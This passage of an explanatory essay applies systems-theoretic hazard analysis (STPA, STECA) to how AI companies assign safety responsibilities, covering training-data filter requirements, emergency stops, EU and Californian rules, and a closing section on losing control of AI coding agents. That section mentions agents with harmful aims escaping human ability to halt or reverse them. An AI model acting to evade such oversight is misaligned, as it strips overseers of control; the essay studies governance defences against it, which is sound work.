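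The loss scenarios explain why a competent team might send its requirements late or get them wrong. In one recurring scenario, the responsible-ML team has too many reviews to do at once, so the product team goes ahead with default or outdated filters. In another, the product team does not say what the product is for or who will use it. The responsible-ML team then has to use generic guidelines, which may exclude culturally specific images that the intended users would want. There may also be no policy for identifying the right requirements, so the team brainstorms them afresh each time. And people may assume that the product's timeline takes precedence.

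These scenarios divide responsibility differently from the unsafe control actions. If the requirements arrive late, the third step of STPA specifies that the responsible-ML team must deliver them before processing starts. But if they were late because context was missing, the product team must also describe the intended use and users by a date that leaves time to write the requirements. If they were late because of overload, the responsibility belongs to whoever decides how many reviewers the company employs and how many products it develops at once. Neither team can fulfil that responsibility, and the map does not include the person who can, much as the clinical map in the sepsis case left out hospital management.

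Similar problems arise after training. The analysts also examined how a company combines a text-to-image model with one filter on users' prompts and another on the generated images, and found 16 unsafe control actions. For example, the responsible-ML team may fail to update the filter thresholds, leaving the product with settings that suited a different use. In the loss scenarios, the causes are lack of time, unclear ownership of the settings and lack of technical knowledge. New filters may also arrive too late for the launch. At this stage, the product team lacks feedback because it adjusts the image model without seeing what the output filter blocks, so it could spend weeks improving a model whose images the filter then withholds from users.

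### The same process under two methods

The results in the supplement first appeared in *Beyond the ML Model* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2023), which compared STPA with failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), an older method that examines a system part by part. The researchers wanted to know whether these methods would reveal social and ethical risks without modification. They interviewed eight people who had developed or evaluated text-to-image models, held workshops with 15 artists who used them, and read published documentation. The lead author then applied both methods to three stages of development and use, spending 10 to 12 hours on each analysis.

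In the FMEA, each way a step could go wrong gets three scores from 1 to 10, for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection. Multiplying the scores gives a priority number, so a failure scored 8, 3 and 5 has a priority of 120. STPA has no such ranking.

| Stage | Failure modes from FMEA | Unsafe control actions from STPA |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing the training data | 22 | 22 |
| Combining the model with filters | 14 | 16 |
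| A filmmaker's use of the product | 11 | 9 |
| Total | 47 | 47 |

The identical totals are a coincidence, since the lists were not exhaustive and failure modes and unsafe control actions are different kinds of things. But both lists include filters that remove too much or too little, and both include a problem that the analysts had not seen discussed before: a filter meant to remove text in other languages might also remove new English words. Such words often originate in marginalised groups, so artists from those groups might find that the model cannot draw what they describe.

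Only the STPA list includes failures in how one team passes requirements to another, partly because the analyses started from different places. The FMEA of data preparation began with six filtering steps, and receiving a requirement was not one of them. One of its published rows gives a missing requirement as the reason sensitive data might go unfiltered, but doesn't identify who should have issued it. An analyst who had added "issue the filtering requirements" to the list of steps would presumably have found that the requirements could be issued late. STPA makes this omission less likely because the analyst has to draw the people who give instructions before looking for faults.

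The comparison does not show which method is better in general. One person led all six analyses, so ideas could easily have carried over from one to another. None of the researchers had ten or more years of experience in safety engineering, and they worked from what people had told them rather than with the development teams. They also had no record of actual failures to check their lists against. Their practical advice still seems sensible. They suggest that the group in charge of a process, such as data preparation, could do its own FMEA, while STPA needs somebody with a view of all the teams and models. They would start STPA earlier because changing how the parts of a system interact is often harder than changing one of the parts.

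### Handovers in working teams

Interviews with people who build machine-learning products suggest that much of what the scenarios above describe does happen. For *Collaboration Challenges in Building ML-Enabled Systems*, Nahar, Zhou and colleagues (2021) interviewed 45 practitioners from 28 organisations. Collaboration was particularly difficult at three points: working out the requirements and dividing them among components, negotiating the quality and quantity of training data, and integrating the work of data scientists with that of software engineers. All three matter for a dataset requirement, because somebody has to derive it from the product's needs, somebody has to find enough data that satisfies it, and the result has to work in the product.

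The organisations differed widely in who held power. In one, a single team of eight built a health product for a government client. Its only data scientist felt somewhat isolated, and the team heard from the client only when something went wrong. In another, a product team hired data scientists from a different company to build a quality-control model for its production process. The product team supplied confidential data, set the requirements and clearly had more bargaining power. A safety requirement would have to pass between different people in each organisation, so a company cannot copy the three-level map from the text-to-image case unchanged. Nahar and colleagues recommend that teams document responsibilities and interfaces clearly, which is roughly what a control structure does. They interviewed few managers and no clients, so their account comes mostly from people who receive requirements.

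One problem listed in *Socio-Technical Anti-Patterns in Building ML-Enabled Software* (2026) is that the requirements given to model teams rarely go beyond accuracy and data security. If so, a data scientist may produce a model that scores well on every requested measure and still creates a hazard. The paper also says that data scientists cannot judge whether a prototype has succeeded unless they evaluate it on measures that matter to the product and its customers. It recommends that several parts of the organisation assess an idea before the data scientists start work.

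Requirements may also change after the handover. In *On the Interaction between Software Engineers and Data Scientists* (2024), a case study of one industrial team, the researchers interviewed two experienced software engineers and two experienced data scientists, who described frequent changes to requirements, mismatched plans, outdated documentation and colleagues who did not know what the others were doing. Four people in one team are a very small sample, but the researchers note that other studies, using different methods, had reported the same difficulties. Outdated documentation is especially awkward for safety requirements, because a data scientist may implement a version that the analyst has since withdrawn.

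The problem extends beyond technical staff. For *Trust and Transparency in AI*, McCormack, Huyskes and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 professionals in Ireland and the UK, in roles from cyber security to marketing. Ten described departments that worked in silos, and ten wanted clearer lines of responsibility. Some said that departments did not want responsibility for AI compliance and thought another department should ensure it. This resembles the attitude Widder and Nafus found along the supply chain, except that here both parties work for the same employer.

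*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of practitioners and found that awareness had grown and the work had become more professional, but training, organisational support and tools suited to daily work still lagged. The studies relied mainly on interviews, and only two included a controlled experiment. There is therefore good evidence that handovers go wrong in similar ways in many places, but much less evidence that any particular way of organising them works better.

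### From a system requirement to a machine-learning requirement

A data scientist can do little with an instruction to keep harmful content out of the training data unless it specifies what counts as harmful, how much may remain and how to measure it. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021) treats translating such instructions into specific requirements as a separate stage of work. AMLAS is a method for building a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is acceptably safe. Its six stages are setting the scope, deriving the safety requirements, managing data, training the model, verifying it and deploying it.

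In the first two stages, developers connect the hazards of the whole system to requirements on the machine-learning component. Those requirements then determine what they must do about data, training and testing. The order matters because, according to the guidance, safety considerations are meaningful only within the wider system and the setting where it operates. The text-to-image scenarios support this point, since even an expert responsible-ML team cannot finish translating hazards into requirements without knowing the context of use. The same picture may be acceptable in a medical textbook and harmful in an app for children.

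AMLAS concerns autonomous systems, but the same step works for an image generator. The product-level constraint might be that the generator must not show users harmful images. This leads to several component requirements, including requirements on the prompt and output filters and a limit on how much harmful material the training data may contain. Somebody then has to derive from that limit how accurate the data filter must be. The requirements become more exact at each level but further removed from the original harm, and each level needs different knowledge. The analyst understands the harm, the product manager understands the users, and the data scientist understands what a filter can do.

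A product manager might now ask a language model to translate an analyst's safety limit into a dataset requirement. *Product Manager Practices for Delegating Work to Generative AI* (2025), based on a survey of 731 product managers and 15 interviews, includes the principle "Accountability must not be delegated to non-human actors" in its title. The model may well draft a better requirement than a hurried manager would, but the manager still has to answer for it, and so needs to understand it well enough to notice if the model has replaced the analyst's limit with a measure that is merely easier to calculate.

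### An invented example: how much harmful data may remain

The following example, with invented numbers, shows how the roles fit together. A company has 10 million image-text pairs, of which 1%, or 100,000, are harmful. A filter scores each pair and removes those that score above a threshold. It misses 2% of the harmful pairs and wrongly removes 5% of the harmless ones.

The filter therefore leaves 2,000 harmful pairs. It also removes 495,000 harmless ones, which leaves 9,405,000. If *h* is the harmful share at the start, *m* the miss rate and *w* the share of harmless pairs that the filter wrongly removes, the harmful share that remains is

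*hm* / [*hm* + (1 − *h*)(1 − *w*)]

With these numbers, the rate is 2,000 divided by 9,407,000, or about 21 harmful pairs per 100,000. A data scientist could truthfully report that the filter catches 98% of harmful material, and a product manager might reasonably think that is excellent.

If, however, the analyst has set a limit of 1 harmful pair per 100,000, the dataset can contain only about 94 harmful pairs. The filter can then miss no more than about 0.09% of the original 100,000 harmful pairs, so it has to be more than 20 times better than it is now. Nobody would have discovered this gap if the analyst had asked only for "an effective filter".

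The data scientist can lower the threshold so that the filter removes more harmful pairs, but it will also remove more harmless ones. If meeting the limit means wrongly removing 20% of harmless pairs, the company loses nearly 2 million of them instead of about half a million. Another option is to add a second filter with the same error rates. If the two filters make mistakes independently, their miss rates can be multiplied, so together they miss only 0.04% of harmful pairs, which easily meets the limit. They also wrongly remove just under 10% of harmless pairs. But two filters trained on similar examples will probably miss many of the same images, and multiplying their miss rates would then underestimate how many harmful pairs remain. If the second filter catches only half of what the first misses, about 11 harmful pairs per 100,000 remain.

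| Decision or task | Responsible role | What the role needs from others |
|---|---|---|
| Set the limit of 1 per 100,000 and define "harmful" | Responsible-AI analyst | The product's purpose and users, from the product manager |
| Choose the filters and thresholds | Data scientist | The limit and the definition, from the analyst |
| Accept the loss of harmless data | Product manager | An estimate of what the product would lose, from the data scientist |
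| Measure what remains | Data scientist | Time and staff for the measurement, from the product manager |
| Receive the measurement and compare it with the limit | Responsible-AI analyst | The result and how the data scientist obtained it, before training begins |

The product manager is the right person to accept the lost data because the loss affects the product's quality and cost. But this authority should be limited, since the lost pairs may not be random. Suppose 100,000 of the harmless pairs have captions in a particular dialect and the filter wrongly removes 60,000 of them. The overall rate of wrong removals could still be about 5%, even though most of the pairs in that dialect are gone. So the data scientist should break the loss down by language and subject, and the analyst should set a second limit on how much of any one group the filter may remove. Otherwise the product manager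 might meet the limit on harmful content in a way that creates another hazard, a dataset without diverse representation.

Reviewers can check the limit by inspecting a random sample of the filtered dataset, but the sample has to be large. If the dataset has 21 harmful pairs per 100,000, a sample of 10,000 will contain about two on average and has roughly a 12% chance of containing none. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below 1 per 100,000, reviewers would have to inspect about 300,000 pairs and find no harmful ones. At five seconds a pair, this would take one person more than ten working weeks.

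Testing the filter on pairs already known to be harmful is much quicker. If it catches all of about 3,200 such pairs, its miss rate can be shown to be below 0.094%. But this works only if those pairs resemble the harmful pairs in the dataset, and if the original estimate that 1% of pairs are harmful is right. If 2% were harmful, the same filter would leave about twice as many as the limit allows. The analyst therefore needs to know how the data scientist made the measurement as well as the result. An analyst who sets a limit without asking how it could be checked may give the data scientist a duty that is impossible to perform.

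The limit of 1 per 100,000 remains a judgement. Developers have limited insight into what a model learns from its data, so the analyst probably could not calculate how often the finished product would generate something harmful at that limit. Tests of the trained model would help, and the analyst should also receive the results and could then tighten or relax the limit for the next version.

### Closing the loop with an approval step

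Rismani and colleagues suggest in the PHASE paper that the missing feedback from data scientist to analyst points to a lack of quality control, and that the company may need a mechanism for approving the quality of its data, though they do not design one. In the example, the mechanism could be a rule that training may not start until the analyst has compared the measurement with the limit and approved the dataset. This would add two arrows to the map, one for the data scientist's report, which gives the analyst feedback, and one for the analyst's approval, which is a control action that the product team cannot ignore.

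The report should go directly to the analyst, because a product manager with an interest in launching may restate the figure of 21 per 100,000 as "98% effective". The product manager should still receive a copy, since a refusal will affect the schedule. Sending an early measurement from a small part of the data would also help, because a filter is much easier to correct before it has processed 10 million pairs.

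Feedback is of little use unless somebody has to act on it. Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025) found this in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* when they applied a modified STPA to an AI assistant that recommends hiking trails. Their first design included a dashboard for monitoring the assistant, but nothing ensured that the operator would look at it regularly or keep looking after too many notifications. They concluded that the design also needed automated alerts, a process for eliminating false ones, and a named person to check in with the operator every month. An approval step similarly needs to specify who may approve, who stands in when that person is away, and what happens if no answer comes.

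The last of these, the approval step, is probably the most important. In the text-to-image scenarios, when the responsible-ML team did not respond, the product team carried on with old filters. With an approval step, training waits until the reviewer responds. This is safer, but an overloaded reviewer whom others could once ignore now holds up the whole product, and people will naturally want to press for quick approval. Unless the company also provides enough reviewers, they may sign off without inspecting much.

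Money can have the same effect. Participants told McCormack and colleagues that bonuses often depended on company objectives such as obtaining a compliance certificate, which gave employees a reason to assess their own systems favourably. Companies also pay their outside auditors, who sometimes discussed their findings with the company before writing the official report. An analyst whose bonus depends on the launch date has a similar incentive to assess the product favourably. Leveson and Thomas's remedy, an independent technical authority, would apply here too, with the analyst reporting to someone outside the product team.

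Independence does not settle who makes the trade-off between safety and profit. One senior data analyst told McCormack and colleagues that in finance and insurance, staff presented options for reducing a model's bias to senior leaders, who chose among them mainly on profitability. This was a good handover in the sense that the people with authority received the information and made a decision, but it lacked a constraint that they could not trade away. In the filter example, a senior leader might choose freely among ways of meeting the limit, but should not be able to change the limit without the analyst's agreement or a recorded decision to overrule it.

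### Launch deadlines

Launch deadlines could prevent teams from following this process, and a good deal of evidence supports that concern. Thirteen of the 15 people whom McCormack and colleagues interviewed described a rush to implement AI without properly considering or reducing the risks. One explanation the PHASE paper gives for a poor safety filter is that the analyst had no time to review the dataset before the launch. Hong and colleagues write that STPA takes too much time and expertise for teams that release software continuously, and that practitioners hesitate to adopt hazard analysis without incentives and support from managers.

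Part of this objection concerns the work the analysis takes, which may be less than it seems. In the 2023 comparison, each stage took the lead author 10 to 12 hours, not counting the interviews and workshops that supplied the information. Staff who already know their own process could skip some of those. They also would not need to repeat the whole analysis for every dataset, as long as the roles, the intended use and the product's capabilities stayed the same. After the analysis, most of the work is in the handover itself, which involves setting limits, measuring results and reading reports.

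Language models can further reduce the time and money that hazard analysis takes. For the hiking assistant, Hong and colleagues used GPT-4o to help list 20 kinds of stakeholder and 145 losses. The model then generated 1,159 hazards in a few minutes for less than two dollars, and they merged these into 50 under human supervision. Current models are far more capable. But a long list creates more work for reviewers, and overloaded reviewers were already one of the main problems in the text-to-image case. Hong and colleagues found that the analysis quickly became unmanageable without technical support, and they designed controls for only three of the 50 hazards. They also warn that developers without safety training may rely too much on the model and produce a shallow analysis. It seems best to let the model draft the list and to use the reviewers' time for deciding which hazards need a requirement.

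The other part of the objection concerns power, which quicker analysis does not address. A product manager who can launch without the analyst's approval may do so even if the review would take only an hour. Rismani and colleagues accept this, writing that STPA needs a company culture that values and funds safety, and that a lack of incentives and resources would hinder adoption despite better guidance. Deng and colleagues similarly want researchers to design measures that fit an organisation's real workflows, instead of isolated tools or compliance documents.

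Setting a launch date is a control action, and it can be unsafe if it leaves no time to check the data. The person who sets the date therefore belongs on the map, with a duty to allow time for the review that the requirement needs. If the date cannot move, this person could narrow the product, for example by releasing it only to a small group of testers, or train it on the part of the data that has already passed. The remaining choice is to launch with the limit unmet. A company that permits this should require the same person to record the decision and attach the analyst's measurement. In the example, the record would state that the dataset contained about 2,000 harmful pairs when the limit allowed 94. An executive willing to sign that record could still launch, and the analyst could then appeal only to someone with authority over the executive.

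## How assigned responsibilities fit legal duties and company role schemes

An analyst overruled by an executive is in a stronger position if someone outside the company can also demand an explanation. European and Californian law now requires some AI developers to describe their internal governance, and two voluntary standards call for much the same. Most of these laws and standards call for a company to name roles, and some call for it to resource them, but none requires it to derive the roles from a hazard analysis.

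### What the rules require

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places many of its duties on providers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Each provider must have a quality management system, a set of written policies and procedures. The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 17* page, lists thirteen things these must cover, including testing, data management and risk management. The last is "an accountability framework setting out the responsibilities of the management and other staff" for all the others.

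The accountability item attaches responsibilities to procedures. Risk management is one of these procedures, so the provider must analyse risks in some way. But the provider could apparently satisfy the item by naming one person to run the risk management system, without saying who must keep each hazard under control. Resource management is a separate item, and the article does not require resources to go to the people who have the duties.

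Providers do not have to comply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026. The high-risk rules now apply from 2 December 2027, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. Smaller companies may scale the quality management system to their size if they keep the level of protection the Act requires. Banks can meet most of Article 17, including the accountability item, by following the governance rules already set by financial law.

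*Quality management system guideline* (2025), a non-binding document from Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, shows what compliance might look like. It proposes a responsible person for each procedure, and suggests assigning the compliance strategy to a lawyer, monitoring after launch to a member of the quality assurance team, and resource management to human resources. The last choice is doubtful because a human resources officer could hardly have relieved the overloaded reviewers in the text-to-image case.

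A European standard for Article 17, known in draft as prEN 18286, should make the expectations more precise. The law firm CMS explains in *The first draft AI Act standard for public consultation* that once the EU adopts and cites the standard, providers who follow it will be presumed to comply. According to the German engineering association VDE, the draft has the provider assign responsibility to top management and then define roles throughout the organisation. STPA instead starts from a loss and identifies who could prevent it, and that person may be quite junior.

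The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models is more detailed about roles. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the part that covers the most advanced models, which its drafters expected to concern only 5 to 15 companies. Under Commitment 8, signatories define four responsibilities:

- Oversight, for example by a risk committee of the board.
- Ownership of the risks, by executives who also run the activities that create them, such as the head of research.
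- Support and monitoring, by an executive who must not run those activities, such as a chief risk officer.
- Assurance that the arrangements are adequate, for example by a head of internal audit.

Signatories must also give these people suitable staff, money, information and computing power. These resources fairly closely match Dobbe's conditions for a controller, since information lets a person observe the process and maintain a model of it, and computing power lets them test it. The head of research is also a sensible owner, because that person has the authority to change the research. But Commitment 8 does not require the chief risk officer to have a veto. Leveson and Thomas's independent technical authority makes technical decisions, whereas the code's independent executive supports and monitors the people who make them.

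Companies can choose whether to sign the code, but the duties behind it are mandatory. The European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for the most advanced models since 2 August 2026. It reports that most of the relevant companies have signed. For signatories, it focuses on whether they follow the code (*AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice*, 2025).

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). Large developers of the most advanced models must write, implement and publish a safety framework, according to the legislative digest in CalMatters' *SB 53*. The law firm ZwillGen says the framework must explain how the developer institutes internal governance controls, but the law lets the developer choose the roles. Developers can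 face civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation, including for failing to follow their own framework. The penalty for breaking their own framework probably encourages developers to write vague ones, since a promise that a named officer will review a model within two days is much easier to break than a promise of "appropriate internal review". Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) compared the law with ten governance principles, including accountability, and found only partial or vague alignment.

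The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its voluntary *AI Risk Management Framework* in 2023. It recommends that organisations document roles and lines of communication, have executives take responsibility for decisions about AI risk, and assign responsibility for deactivating a system whose behaviour is inconsistent with its intended use. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from the same year, requires top management to assign responsibilities and authorities and to provide resources. Its guidance advises organisations to consider identified risks when assigning roles, which is the closest any of these texts comes to hazard analysis.

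| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Must the company name roles? | Must it resource them? | Must it derive them from hazards? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 17 | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 | Yes, for each procedure | It must manage resources, but not role by role | No |
| EU code of practice, Commitment 8 | Voluntary | Yes, for four set responsibilities | Yes | No |
| California's SB 53 | In force | Not expressly | Not expressly | No |
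| NIST framework | Voluntary | Yes | It should take resource needs into account | No |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Voluntary, with certification available | Yes, with authorities | Yes | Advised to consider identified risks |

A company that has done a hazard analysis can reuse it for any of these legal duties or role schemes. In the sepsis case, the requirement that a physician review each variable would go under data management in an Article 17 system, with the data processing team named as responsible. Working out the safety requirements from a list of roles is much harder, because naming a chief data officer doesn't show that a physician needs to review the variables.

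### Charts, lines of defence and internal audit

Most companies will first turn to the methods they already use to divide up work. The most common is probably the RACI chart, a table with tasks down the side and roles across the top. A letter in each cell shows whether that role is responsible (does the task), accountable (approves it and answers for the result), consulted (gives advice beforehand) or informed (hears about it). By convention, each task has exactly one accountable role. These terms do not quite match those of hazard analysis. On a RACI chart, the responsible role carries out a task, whereas in hazard analysis, responsibility for control continues whether or not anyone has scheduled a task.

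The three lines of defence model, which is common in banking, divides risk management across a whole company. Jonas Schuett proposed in *Three Lines of Defense Against Risks from AI* (2023) that AI developers adopt it. The first line is the research and product teams that create the risks and manage them day to day. The second is specialists, such as a risk or compliance team, who advise and challenge the first line. The third is internal auditors, who report to the board on whether the other two are working. Commitment 8 of the EU code closely resembles this model, with the board overseeing owners, monitors and assurers.

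Schuett argues that the three lines of defence model could reveal risks that nobody covers and help the board supervise management. The model would show that a company had no second line, but it is less likely to show that the second line receives a dataset too late to review it, because the lines describe types of work rather than what particular people pass to each other and when.

Internal audit can look more closely at a single product. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) sets out a procedure in which auditors define the scope of the audit, map the people involved, collect documents, test the system, and then reflect on the results and recommend changes. They work while the product is still in development and can see training data and unfinished models that outsiders usually cannot. The procedure borrows failure mode and effects analysis from safety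 engineering, so it starts from what could go wrong. Its weakness, which Raji and colleagues acknowledge, is that the auditors share an employer with the people they audit. The company also still needs to make someone responsible for acting on the findings.

### Stopping a deployment on a chart and on a map

An invented example shows how a RACI chart and a control structure represent the same duty. A company runs an image generator inside a drawing app for children. The app produces 30,000 images an hour, and a filter blocks harmful ones. At 6 p.m. on a Friday, a faulty update to the filter lets through one harmful image in every 500, or one a minute. The company has prepared the following chart.

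| Task | Engineer on call | Responsible-AI analyst | Product manager | Head of product | Lawyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watch for harmful images | | Responsible | Accountable | Informed | |
| Decide to stop the generator | Informed | Consulted | Responsible | Accountable | Consulted |
| Switch it off | Responsible | Informed | Accountable | Informed | Informed |
| Decide to restart it | Informed | Consulted | Responsible | Accountable | Consulted |

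This is a good chart by the usual standards, because every task has one accountable role and somebody to do the work. It also settles who is responsible for stopping the generator, which many companies leave open, so the head of product cannot later claim that this was up to the analyst.

To draw the control structure, an analyst starts from the running generator and asks who can act on it and what they can see. The engineer on call can switch it off, but may do so only when told to. The head of product has the authority to order a stop but receives no information directly from the generator. Parents' complaints go to customer support, which is not on the chart and sends the analyst a list every morning at eight.

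Everyone follows the chart in responding to Friday's fault, but the generator stays on for 20 hours and 10 minutes after the update. The complaints wait 14 hours for the morning list. The analyst then takes an hour to confirm the problem, the product manager takes three to get the lawyer's advice, and reaching the head of product on a Saturday takes another two. The engineer then switches the generator off in ten minutes. By then, the app has shown about 1,210 harmful images.

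In STPA terms, the unsafe control action is the head of product ordering the stop too late. The loss scenarios are that feedback is missing overnight and that several people must speak in sequence before anyone acts. One remedy is an automatic alert when complaints jump. If parents report one in five harmful images, support will have about six complaints after half an hour, when it normally has almost none. Another remedy is to let the engineer stop the generator without asking permission. If the alert comes at 30 minutes and the engineer stops the generator ten minutes later, the app will have shown about 40 harmful images.

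A careful manager could have put all this on the RACI chart by adding a column for customer support and a deadline for each task. But the method doesn't prompt anyone to do so, because a chart without deadlines or feedback still looks complete.

The analyst also has to consider when stopping would itself be unsafe. Stopping the drawing app unnecessarily does little harm, so the engineer can have wide discretion. But physicians may take the sepsis alert's silence to mean that an infant is at low risk, so whoever switches it off must tell the ward immediately. Otherwise, the stop creates the hazard it was meant to prevent. A company could also restart the generator too soon. On the chart, the head of product only has to consult the analyst before restarting, and could go ahead over the analyst's objection while the filter is still faulty. Requiring the analyst's approval would be safer.

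California may eventually legislate on this duty. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Felix Moses, 2026) describes an executive order of September 2026 that told state agencies to develop recommendations on matters including "kill switches" and auditors embedded in AI companies. On 18 November, the governor's office announced next steps on mandatory safety standards (*Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). The company already had a switch on that Friday evening, so a rule that merely required one would not have helped.

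### When a simple scheme is enough

The RACI chart still has many advantages. A team can draw one in a single meeting, much faster than it could complete a hazard analysis. Most managers have used one, and people who have worked in a bank will recognise the three lines of defence, but few have seen a control structure.

Charts are also easy to audit. Someone who knows nothing about machine learning can check that each task has one accountable person, that this person still works there and that their job description agrees. For example, a reader can quickly spot a mistake in AESIA's guideline, where the summary table assigns the risk management system to a chief data officer or the system's owner but the detailed text suggests a chief risk officer. Control structures are harder to audit, because only someone who knows how the organisation works can spot an error such as a missing feedback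 arrow. Two competent analysts may also draw different control structures for the same company, which makes it harder for a regulator to compare companies.

For many duties, the extra analysis would not be worth the effort. Archiving technical documents a week late, for example, usually does no harm. A control structure is worth building for duties where a missing or late action could lead directly to a loss, and a company might have only a handful of these for each product. After analysing them, it could add the results to its chart, including deadlines and the source of each person's information. Auditors could then check a familiar document, and staff could read it without learning STPA.

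### Whether more governance can reduce control

A company that follows every rule in this way could end up with a risk committee, a compliance team, an ethics board and several layers of approval. In *The Governance Inversion Hypothesis*, Victor Frimpong (2026), a lecturer at SBS Swiss Business School, proposes that regulatory pressure can increase these formal structures while reducing the company's actual ability to change, stop or override an AI system.

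Frimpong suggests four ways this could happen. First, authority fragments as more departments share it. In a bank's lending system, for example, separate teams may handle the infrastructure, the regulations, the liability, the data and the lending itself. Second, companies create symbolic bodies, such as advisory committees without a veto. Third, companies come to depend on outside suppliers whose models they cannot inspect, but must still answer for the results. Fourth, decisions slow down because people with oversight roles are unsure whether they may act, or fear liability if they do.

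The argument is theoretical. Frimpong presents the six propositions as exploratory and states that the paper does not test causal relationships. The paper cites an earlier study by Frimpong and Botchey (2026) as evidence that AI governance roles are often advisory and poorly resourced. Interviews by Rakova and colleagues and by McCormack and colleagues suggest something similar. But this evidence shows only that governance is weak in many companies. Supporting the hypothesis would require evidence that control fell because governance grew.

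The four mechanisms also differ in how well they support that claim. A committee without a veto may be useless, but it does not take control away from anyone unless others become less careful because it exists. Dependence on suppliers certainly reduces control, but companies buy models mainly because building them is expensive, and would do so without any regulation. Frimpong argues that companies also buy compliance tools from suppliers as the rules multiply, which is plausible but probably explains little of the dependence. Fragmentation and delay are more convincing, and the drawing app illustrates both. Adding a lawyer to the consultation took three more hours, and the app produced about 180 more harmful images in that time.

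How quickly a company can stop an AI system depends less on how many people are involved than on how their powers are combined. If five people must all agree, the system runs until the last one does, but if any of them can stop it alone, it runs only until the first one decides to. Frimpong recommends concentrating the power of veto, which would be better than requiring five signatures. For an emergency stop, though, it may be better still to deliberately give several people the power to act alone. A RACI chart tends to rule this out because it allows only one accountable role.

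Researchers could use the postponed EU rules to test Frimpong's hypothesis. They could time drills in which companies stop a faulty system, before and after December 2027, and compare companies that provide high-risk systems with similar companies outside the rules. If the first group became slower and the second did not, that would be some evidence for the hypothesis. If the first group became faster, that would support the usual assumption that regulation improves control.

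### Tools for regulators

Some researchers want regulators to use STAMP themselves. *The role of the STAMP model in the emergence of AI perils* (Chatzimichailidou, Dokas and Guo, 2024), presented at a workshop at MIT, proposes "AI Accountability and Responsibility Tools" for attributing the actions and decisions of AI systems to specific organisations, especially when several AI agents interact. A regulator would begin by asking what the system is, what process needs controlling, and who controls it with what responsibilities.

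They are partly motivated by the Hackitt report, a 2018 review of building regulation in England, which found that a project's size or complexity did not seem to affect how regulators oversaw it, and that penalties were too small to deter anyone. They also have a precedent for fitting the method into existing law. Chatzimichailidou helped introduce STPA into the risk management process that European rail companies must follow, which was possible because that process does not prescribe a particular technique. AI providers have a similar choice under Article 17.

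The presentation states an aim but includes no finished tool, so there is nothing yet to evaluate. The idea does address one difficulty with using control structures across a supply chain, where no single company has the standing to map all the others. A regulator with legal powers to demand documents could map them, but many governments may not be ready to. Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for matters such as controlling deployment or reporting incidents. Their report recommends dividing responsibility according to each actor's actual control, access to information and ability to respond, which is close to what a control structure records.

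A STAMP analysis usually finds several controllers at fault, which makes it hard to attribute a loss to one organisation. Suppose a traveller's booking agent accepts a fare that an airline's pricing agent has miscalculated, and the traveller loses money. The analysis might show that the airline had not tested its agent on that route, that the developer of the booking agent had set no limit on unusual prices, and that the traveller had switched off confirmations. Since STAMP does not determine each party's share of the fault, a tool could more realistically give the regulator a list of parties to question, noting what each could have known and done before the booking went through.

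## Finding unassigned responsibilities in AI companies' published safety frameworks

To learn who controls risks inside an AI company, outsiders usually have to rely on what the company publishes. The most useful document is often the company's safety framework, its policy for assessing and limiting severe risks from its models. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) applied three methods of hazard analysis to these frameworks and related documents, and found that several important powers had no named holder.

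They studied the risk of losing control of AI coding agents, which write and change a company's own software. They define loss of control as a state in which people can no longer reliably constrain, audit, reverse or halt an AI's changes in time to prevent serious harm. STAMP treats every accident as a failure to control something, so it covers this risk without a special theory. An agent with harmful aims is one possible cause, but a company could also lose control of a perfectly obedient agent if the only person allowed to stop it were asleep.

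### Reading a framework as a design document

The first method, Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA), comes from a 2015 thesis by Cody Fleming at MIT. Engineers use it early in a project, when they may have little more than a "concept of operations", a document that describes who will control the system, what they may do and what information they will receive. The analyst turns this document into a control structure and looks for missing or inconsistent parts, which are much cheaper to fix then than after the system is built.

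AI companies do not publish a concept of operations, so Carlucci and colleagues wrote one for an imaginary company. They combined the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, the companies' reports on particular models, and Californian and European law. Because the result is a composite, a gap in it may not exist at every one of the three companies.

They then recorded each control relationship as a row listing the controller, the control action, the process it affects and the feedback the controller receives. This gave 21 rows and 15 controllers, of which five were AI systems, four were pieces of infrastructure and six were human roles. In STECA, the analyst checks such a model by asking whether each loop is complete, whether the controllers' responsibilities are adequate to keep the system safe, and whether controllers that affect the same process coordinate.

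An analyst who knows the industry could fill a blank with a sensible guess. To avoid this, Carlucci and colleagues marked each entry as stated, implied or absent. For example, a document that says somebody reviews code implies that this person sees the code. The exception was for practices so common that nobody would assume they were absent just because a document didn't mention them. The team counted these as present.

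In a second pass, they compared the requirements from this model with outside research, investigative journalism and whistleblowers' accounts. They judged whether the evidence showed that the company met each requirement, showed that it did not, or left the question open. They turned every open question into a specific request for disclosure.

### Four actions with nobody to take them

The first pass identified about 50 gaps and inconsistencies. The documents were fairly detailed about day-to-day work such as monitoring agents and reviewing code, and most questions about that work concerned whether the checks were fast or broad enough. The documents contained much less about who sets policy and who coordinates the people carrying it out. The following rows, slightly simplified, show the difference.

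| Control action | Named controller | Stated feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Review code before it joins the shared codebase | Human code reviewer | The code, test results and an AI reviewer's findings |
| Investigate reported incidents | Safety oversight team | Staff reports and escalated cases |
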